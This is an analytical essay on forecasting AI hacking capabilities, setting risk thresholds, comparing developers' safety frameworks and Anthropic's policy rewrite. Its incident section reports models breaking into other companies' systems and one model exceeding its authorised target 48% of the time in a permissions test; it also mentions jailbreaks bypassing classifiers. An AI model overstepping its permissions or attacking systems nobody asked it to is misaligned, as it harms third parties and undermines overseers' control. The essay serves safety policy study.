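When a model lands well above the trend line, the measurement may be wrong, progress may have jumped once, or progress may have sped up for good. Suppose the doubling time was 4.7 months, the worrying capability was four doublings away, and a new model appears two doublings above the line. If the measurement was wrong, the capability is still about 19 months away. If there was a single jump, the remaining two doublings will take about 9 months at the old rate. If progress is now also twice as fast, those two doublings will take less than 5 months.

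Later models can show whether progress jumped once or also sped up. After a single jump, they should stay about two doublings above the old trend line. If progress is also twice as fast, they should be more than three doublings above it within six months. But measurement error can easily hide a difference of about one doubling. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings.

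Measurement is worst for the newest models because few tasks are hard enough to test them. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. These results are good evidence that both models are above the old trend, but they don't reliably show how far above. METR had the same difficulty. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers longer tasks, but its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

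A trend can also seem to speed up because some doublings are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this also holds for hacking tasks, part of the speed-up in AISI's trend may come from models passing through this easier range, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was in the middle of it.

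Another check is whether different measures speed up together. OpenAI recently published data on how well 13 of its models predict held-out code before they receive further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026, and found that the models had been improving about seven times faster since then. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't, so the better fit alone is weak evidence that progress sped up. Two broader capability indices show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone explains the gap, officials shouldn't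 assume that dangerous capabilities are also growing seven times faster.

Looking at each developer separately also helps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a general index of capability and internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR estimated, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that capabilities had advanced at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR argued that a single jump was not the whole explanation. The commenter dprkay redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fitted quite well.

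The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), instead reads the same history as one speed-up at each company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, perhaps because they adopted the same training method at different times. Someone who tracks only the world's best model sees first one company's speed-up and then the other's, and may conclude that progress keeps accelerating. This reading is plausible, but the data for each company are sparse.

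AISI's two surprising models came from different companies, so an error specific to one model is unlikely to explain both. Officials have less time than before whether there was a jump or a faster trend. In the hypothetical example, either one cuts the lead time from 19 months to 9 or less.

### What a narrow set of tasks leaves out

AISI measures time horizons on self-contained tasks in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A longer time horizon on these tasks doesn't show that a model has improved at the other steps of an attack, such as avoiding the security team or finding a way to profit.

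METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions, and software can usually score them. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so an 8-hour task is what a new hire could do in a day. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of software scoring it.

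The November update tested models on some work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI's Kelly Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the standard it expects of employees.

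AI time horizons may be much longer on benchmarks than in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated horizons on METR's scale with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. But Naam estimated the METR horizons from another index, and staff may give AI some tasks that nobody could do.

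Real hacking probably resembles the tests more than real research does. A model can check its own progress because an attack either works or it doesn't, and a criminal who can try a hundred companies may not need 80% reliability. However, failed attempts can alert defenders, which AISI's narrow tasks don't measure. A 33-fold discount would be much too large for attacks on neglected systems, but it might be reasonable for attacks on a bank with a good security team.

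### Incidents and discoveries outside tests

Evidence from real systems is valuable partly because its errors differ from those of evaluations. A previously unknown flaw in widely used software can't have been in a model's training data, and no evaluator has simplified the target. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding such flaws with recent models. These reports are strong evidence that models can do part of an attacker's work, but they usually concern successes. If a company announces that a model found 20 serious flaws, it matters whether the model flagged 25 possible flaws or 25,000, and how much of the work human experts did.

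Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed breaches of other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI also reported a breach of its own infrastructure on 19 July, during a set of hacking evaluations. AISI had already found in tests that models could take over small, undefended networks without help, so these incidents shouldn't have much changed anyone's view of what models could do. They were more informative about whether a model would attack systems nobody had asked it to attack, which tests of hacking ability don't measure.

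OpenAI later built a test for this, drawing on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A behaviour that common would have been easy to find before the incident if someone had tested for it. The newer model's score is encouraging, but how much so depends on the number of trials, because zero violations in 100 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%.

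Gebru and Bender (2026) argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* that the incidents mainly exposed poor security, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. If a weaker model or ordinary malware would probably have got in too, a breach is weak evidence of a new capability. It is still evidence of risk, because plenty of real companies have poor security. Establishing how good the target's defences were would help officials decide how much to update on capability and on risk.

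Reporting bias also affects what officials hear about. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share that someone notices and links to AI × share that someone discloses

Reports of AI incidents can double while the number of incidents stays the same, if a company installs better monitoring or a new law requires disclosure. Developers keep detailed records of what their own models do, so their accidents are relatively easy to spot. A criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no such records with a developer, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of harm that comes from developers' own accidents and understate the share from deliberate misuse. Companies have reason to hide embarrassing breaches, but they may also want to publicise incidents that make their models look powerful.

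The absence of incidents is evidence too, and its strength depends on how many incidents people would have noticed. Suppose officials think it equally likely that criminals can or can't use a model for a certain kind of attack. If they can, officials expect five attacks a year. Assuming that attacks happen independently and that there are no false reports, the chance of hearing about none is:

chance of no reports = e^(−expected number of reports)

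If investigators would link 80% of attacks to AI, officials should expect four reports a year. A year without any would happen about 2% of the time, so it should lower their belief from 50% to about 2%. If investigators would link only 10% of attacks to AI, a year without reports should lower it only to 38%. Even at the 80% rate, one month without reports after a release should lower it only to about 42%.

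When disasters are rare, a lack of incidents gives almost no evidence about how likely they are. The two expert estimates given earlier put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and 1.5%. A year without one is almost equally likely under either estimate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99. Ten such years would lower the ratio only to 0.89, so officials can't wait for experience to show which estimate is right.

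## Where to set thresholds and why people disagree

People can't determine from experience how likely a rare disaster is, so governments and developers have to decide in advance what finding would make them act. They usually do this by setting a threshold, which can be an amount of computing power used to train a model, a score on a test, a description of what the model can do, or a level of risk.

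| Threshold | What it measures | How reliable the measurement is | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | High, and available before training starts | Misses efficient models and gains made after training |
| Test score | Performance on particular tasks | High for a fixed set-up | Models outgrow the test or have seen the answers |
| Capability description | What the model would enable somebody to do | Moderate, since people must interpret several tests | Vague wording, and no account of attackers' numbers or of defences |
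| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Low | Estimates vary enormously, and a developer can pick a convenient one |

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and required less of developers, mainly that they notify the government and report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold.

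Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, which makes it a convenient first filter. But it doesn't reflect how people use the finished model. For instance, a larger token budget can make a model much better at hacking with no change in training compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore proposes using compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

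Test scores give a clear yes or no, but only while the test works. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was worried about contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A rule tied to the original score would have relied on a test the developer no longer trusted.

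Other industries often use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Engineers have decades of experience with aircraft and reactors, but experts' estimates of outbreak risk from AI differ so widely that a company could find its model above or below a risk threshold depending on which expert it asked.

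### Using risk to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A government or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model (a threat model with probabilities attached) to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. That capability would become the threshold, and decisions about particular models would depend mainly on whether they had reached it.

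For instance, the hypothetical novice from the biology example had a 20% chance of making a workable plan without AI, and a 0.1% chance of completing an attack. Suppose a government will accept models that add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and that one novice tries each year. A model that helps only with planning reaches this limit when it raises the chance of a workable plan from 20% to 40%, because the chance of a completed attack then doubles to 0.2%. The capability threshold would be a doubling of the share of novices who can make a workable plan, which evaluators could test in a trial.

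But if ten novices try each year, the model reaches the limit when it raises the chance of a workable plan to only 22%. A trial would need about 13,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and Active Site's laboratory trial had 153. Nobody knows how many people would try, so the calculation alone isn't enough to set a reliable threshold.

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a company required to stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They still see advantages in stating the limit. Officials can use it to compare biological and cyber risks in the same units, such as expected deaths. Capability thresholds chosen separately may permit very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready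 to sell, that whatever risk it carries is acceptable.

Considering how likely harm is can also loosen a threshold. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict if attackers can't get the model or society has good defences. They recommend that risk estimates inform capability thresholds and individual decisions but determine neither, at least until the estimates improve. That seems right, since even a poor risk model shows which unknown number matters most.

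### When acting is worth its cost

Whichever kind of threshold they use, officials need to know how sure they should be before they act. A simple rule compares the cost of acting with the harm it would prevent:

act if: probability that the danger is real > cost of acting ÷ harm that acting would prevent if the danger is real

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year. If a model has a certain capability, it adds a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm, and the safeguard halves that chance. The expected harm is then $10 billion a year, and the safeguard prevents $5 billion of it. Officials should require the safeguard if they think there is more than a 4% chance that the model has the capability, because 4% of $5 billion is the $200 million that the safeguard costs.

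The answer depends heavily on the 1%. The next table varies that figure and applies the rule to the easy and hard tests from the earlier example, in which officials initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Added yearly chance of harm, if the capability is real | Expected harm prevented each year | Act if the probability is above | Test results that justify acting |
|---|---|---|---|
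| 1% | $5 billion | 4% | Any result except failing the easy test |
| 0.1% | $500 million | 40% | Only passing the hard test |
| 0.01% | $50 million | Never | None |

In the last row, the safeguard costs four times as much as the harm it prevents, even if the model is certainly dangerous. It would break even at an added chance of 0.04%. Two ministers can therefore agree on the model's score and on how likely it is to have the capability, but still disagree about the threshold. More testing of the model wouldn't resolve this, because they disagree about attackers, materials and defences.

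Published estimates can support a very low threshold. In GovAI's bioterrorism scenario, AI adds about $100 billion a year in expected harm. A $200 million safeguard that halved that harm would be worth its cost if the scenario had more than a 0.4% chance of being real. But the 2025 laboratory trial was only just consistent with that scenario, so officials shouldn't simply adopt the 0.4% threshold.

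The burden of acting is easier to estimate, at least for the company that bears it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Safeguards also block legitimate work by scientists and security staff, and this part of the burden on society is harder to measure.

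Some people also reject the idea that a safeguard's benefit must exceed its cost. British safety law requires companies to keep certain risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and they can usually refuse a further measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean ten times the benefit, the 4% threshold would fall to 0.4%, and officials in the last row of the table would act above 40% instead of never. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call the British principle vague and blame it for stifling innovation.

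### How three developers word their thresholds

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are easiest to compare on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's list of capability thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

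| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Stands in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| **OpenAI** | Gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
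| **Google DeepMind** | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do "significant" harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a "severe" scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds. Their lower ones concern novices and known weapons, and their upper ones concern experts and new weapons. Google DeepMind's two thresholds both concern the same attackers but differ in the size of the harm, so it has no separate threshold for helping experts create something new, although experts might gain more from AI per attempt than novices do. Its upper threshold comes closest to including probability, because it mentions expected harm. Its thresholds also cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

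None of the three gives a number for how much help is too much. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate was that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Under the existing wording, a company could call that help either meaningful or minor. A more precise threshold might be that at least 20% of novices with AI complete the trial's core tasks, compared with under 7% without it. Outsiders could check that, but someone would still have to justify the number and repeat the trial for new models.

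The size of the harm is also unclear. A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower threshold but criticises the policy for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice. OpenAI gives two sets of figures. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet both documents describe the novice threshold in the same words. If OpenAI had worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, such different definitions of harm would probably have led to different thresholds.

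In an independent assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The raters object to policies that use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions to them.

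These scores predate the 2026 policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the raters acknowledge that they scored companies' written policies, not their actions. Low scores are also unsurprising when the standards come from much older industries. However, a company that matched the highest scorer on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore avoid much of the vagueness by borrowing from each other's policies.

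### Fixed lines or overall judgement

Supporters of fixed lines want a policy to state in advance which result would cross a threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave outsiders unable to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its promises. Outsiders can also easily see when a company weakens an explicit limit. The case for fixed lines is strongest when a company is about to release a valuable product, because that is when it is most tempted to take advantage of flexible wording.

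Developers reply that fixed tests go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring an overall argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic says that predefined tests can miss new risks or turn out stricter than the threshold they represent, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. It also revised its definition of automated AI research twice between April and July 2026, and says that threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

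OpenAI combines the two. Models first take automated tests with threshold scores set in advance. A group of senior staff then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, and can ask for deeper research. OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that some of its tests, like the easy test in the earlier example, are better at ruling a capability out than at showing that a model has it.

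OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how judgement can add more direct evidence than any multiple-choice score could. The company's upper threshold for hacking, which it calls Critical, covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts set the model to attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them, including one that started from a web page and ran commands on the computer.

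But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI to decide how many successes, on how many systems, count as "many". The consequences of reaching the Critical level also needed interpretation. The policy requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level and was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Other work on the model continued. That may well have been sensible, but nobody could have predicted from the policy which work would stop.

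A fixed threshold seems most useful for deciding when a company must investigate and tell somebody, because a false alarm at that stage does little harm. Judgement is more useful for deciding what to conclude from the investigation. Companies could make that judgement easier to check by writing down beforehand which findings would lead them to each conclusion.

### Absolute or marginal risk

Developers also disagree with their critics about whether a threshold should depend on what other companies do. A company can keep the risk from its own model below a fixed level (an absolute standard) or assess how much its model adds to the danger that other models already create (a marginal standard).

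Anthropic used to take the absolute view. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

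The decision rule supports this argument by showing that the marginal argument can be correct for every developer and still lead to a bad result for everybody. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and attackers use the least protected one. If only one developer buys the $200 million safeguard, attackers switch to another model and the safeguard prevents nothing, so no developer should buy it on its own. If all five buy it, they spend $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so acting together is justified above a probability of 20%.

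Stelling and colleagues warn of the same outcome, a collective weakening of standards, when companies measure their risk against competitors. The three developers have different protections against it:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must admit publicly that it has done so, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.
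- Anthropic must publish its reasoning about competitors and explain what it has done to promote regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps oversee the company) must both approve. It also promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it clearly leads the field.
- Google DeepMind can count the abilities and protections of other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no special conditions for doing so.

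OpenAI's conditions are the hardest to abuse, because they stop it from lowering its safeguards to match the weakest competitor's. Two companies that both followed them could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Even so, reports should always state the absolute risk as well, or ministers may miss the need for a rule that covers every developer.

### How much margin to leave

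A model can become more dangerous between tests, and attackers may elicit more capability from it than evaluators did. Many policies therefore call for action before a model reaches the danger level.

The hacking trend suggests how large a margin might need to be. Suppose models become dangerous at an 8-hour time horizon, evaluators test every six months, and horizons double every 4.7 months. Between tests, the horizon could grow about 2.4-fold. If attackers can also use larger token budgets that make horizons seven times as long, the total margin is about 17-fold. Evaluators who use the smaller budget should then raise the alarm when they measure a horizon of about 28 minutes.

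If attackers turned out not to use the larger budgets, the alarm would come about 13 months earlier than necessary. During that time, the developer would pay for safeguards, and legitimate users would put up with them, for little benefit.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would stay below a threshold even after considerable scaling up. A year later Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

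Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting its alert thresholds below the danger level. It can move the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up, and it can also move them if a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the danger level. This flexibility is useful when the first threshold was badly placed, but it could also let a company raise the threshold each time a model reaches it. Publishing each change and the reason for it would help readers tell which is happening.

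OpenAI leaves a margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, as it has done even without direct evidence of a crossing. This makes sense when the break-even probability is as low as 4%, since the probability of a crossing that can't be ruled out will often be at least that high, but it makes less sense when the break-even probability is 40%. Anthropic has found that confidently ruling out a threshold gets harder as models improve, so this approach will trigger action more often over time.

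Officials who apply the decision rule directly should be careful about also lowering the threshold to add a margin. If they have already raised their probability to allow for weak elicitation, a lower threshold may count the same problem twice. Margins are most useful where a policy has a fixed line and nobody recalculates the probability.

Leaving no margin is also risky because models can quickly reach a threshold that seemed distant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 policy, called the lower cyber threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing that policy, OpenAI found that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

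### Public or secret thresholds

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the details of tests. A published list of the steps at which novices fail could help someone trying to make a weapon, and published hacking tasks soon end up in training data. A developer that knows the exact pass mark can also adjust its model, or its testing, to score just below it. The United States keeps its threshold for hacking ability classified.

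However, most of these reasons apply much more to the tasks than to the threshold. A government could publish a threshold such as "can break into a moderately well-defended company network without human help" and keep its simulated networks private. Critics could then argue about where the threshold should be, and companies would know what to prepare for. If the threshold is secret, neither is possible, and the public can't tell if officials change it.

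Anthropic partly addresses this in the reports that explain its decisions. It allows itself to remove material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full version. If the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research, and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the report's conclusion, outside reviewers must also see the full version and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic itself judges whether these two conditions are met, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

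The same arrangement could work for a secret government threshold. A few qualified outsiders would see the full version and publish an opinion on whether it was reasonable. This would be a weaker check than publishing the threshold, but much better than leaving the review to the people who set it.

### Developers or governments

For now, developers choose most thresholds. They know their models best and can change a policy quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, some to correct thresholds that turned out to measure the wrong thing. Few legislatures could amend a law that often. Setting thresholds is also technically difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that all the Forum's members treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting and evaluating thresholds for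 them can still be challenging.

The main argument for having governments set thresholds is that the public bears most of the risk. In the worked example, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year, but little of that harm would fall on the developer. Even if it knew the model was dangerous, a developer acting only in its own interest wouldn't buy the safeguard unless it expected to bear at least 4% of the damage, or $40 billion. Reputation and conscience can make companies do more, and some clearly do. But a company's idea of acceptable risk is a poor guide to what everyone else would accept.

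Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, and encourage companies to experiment with thresholds in the meantime. Some developers largely agree. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Google DeepMind says its security recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them. A government can also solve the problem of the five developers by requiring the safeguard from all of them at once.

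Laws that hold companies to their own policies are a weaker substitute. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a commitment with a precise threshold than a promise to act "as appropriate", so unless the law also requires precision, it gives companies a reason to be vague.

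Governments could decide how much risk is acceptable, since that is a question of values. Developers, who know the technology, would then propose the capabilities and tests that correspond to that level of risk, and an outside body would check the proposals. American nuclear regulators already use broad safety goals to help decide which specific requirements plants must meet. For AI, governments have so far mostly left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

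## Acting while the evidence is ambiguous

Officials often have to decide what to do about a model before anyone can show whether it is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The first edition, from January 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. In the second edition, from February 2026, the risk of acting early is described as entrenching measures that don't work. This wording is more useful because an unnecessary safeguard does little damage if officials can drop it once they know more.

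Anthropic has faced this dilemma over biological weapons since 2025, and has published much of its reasoning.

### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then rules fixed in advance. If a model reached a capability threshold, it needed a matching package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 onwards mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned what more capable models would be like.

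The level 3 threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, no test had shown that the model had crossed this threshold. But the company could no longer make a good case that it hadn't, so it turned on the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also made the model's weights harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

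About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the danger came from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

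People disagree about how much protection the safeguards provided. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, thinks Anthropic's models would be much easier to jailbreak without the policy, but in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he is "pretty uncertain" whether this was worth all the effort. One commenter on the post, who admits to having spent only about five hours thinking about the question, believes that about ten hours' work can still jailbreak basically any model, which would hardly slow down someone serious about building a weapon. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

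These doubts affect the case for acting early. In the earlier example, a $200 million safeguard that halved the harm was worth requiring if officials thought there was more than a 4% chance that the model was dangerous. If the safeguard prevented only a tenth of the harm, that chance would have to be more than 20%.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic still couldn't say which side of the threshold its models were on. They passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported the laboratory trial with novices described earlier, and found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. It called this range of evidence a "zone of ambiguity".

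This undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act as well. But because Anthropic was itself uncertain, it had "a weak external case". It also found that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that it couldn't meet some of the policy's future requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strictest security standard on its scale, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

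Anthropic therefore rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes the main changes. The company no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. It now recommends that the whole industry protect model weights from state-level thieves, but no longer commits to doing so itself. The May 2025 safeguards stay in place. Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, which will cover models it uses only internally if they could pose significant extra risks. It promised a public "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals as well, and grades its own progress towards them.

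The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out its models having reached. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. The rewrite came two weeks later and left only a much higher threshold for AI research. However, Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models without waiting for them to reach the old threshold.

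### Pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. His main complaint is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could achieve this only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore knew that finding a model had crossed a threshold could do the company great damage, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. However, he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

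This is a significant admission from someone inside a developer. If staff feel pressure to report a negative result, that result is more likely even when the model is dangerous, so it is weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a dangerous model failed an easy test 5% of the time, and a reported failure could lower officials' estimate of the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If the company would explain away one in five passes by dangerous models, it would report those models as failing 24% of the time, and the same report would lower the estimate only to about 5%.

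Karnofsky's second argument is that a unilateral pause probably wouldn't have worked. He doubts that if a company paused today because its models had become dangerous, governments and other companies would act, as some people hope. He also says that bringing about such a pause was never a core goal of these policies. He expects a careful company to lose its ability to show that risk is low long before it can convince others that risk is high. If it pauses in between, he expects most people to see it as "crying wolf", while competitors find it easier to raise money and hire. He thinks the leader in a race is better placed to propose slowing down than a company that has already stopped. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in other circumstances, but doesn't want Anthropic to be committed to one.

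Officials who act whenever they are 10% sure a model is dangerous will later find that it was harmless about nine times in ten. That doesn't make the policy wrong, because it is meant to prevent a very large harm, but the public may see only the false alarms. The policy is easier to sustain when it requires a cheap filter than when it requires a pause that makes a company lose its lead.

Critics reply that the commitments were meant for the moment when keeping them would hurt. The commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, and calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The commenter also says they warned that security against state hackers was unachievable, and that employees dismissed the warning. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied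 on the broken promises when making important decisions.

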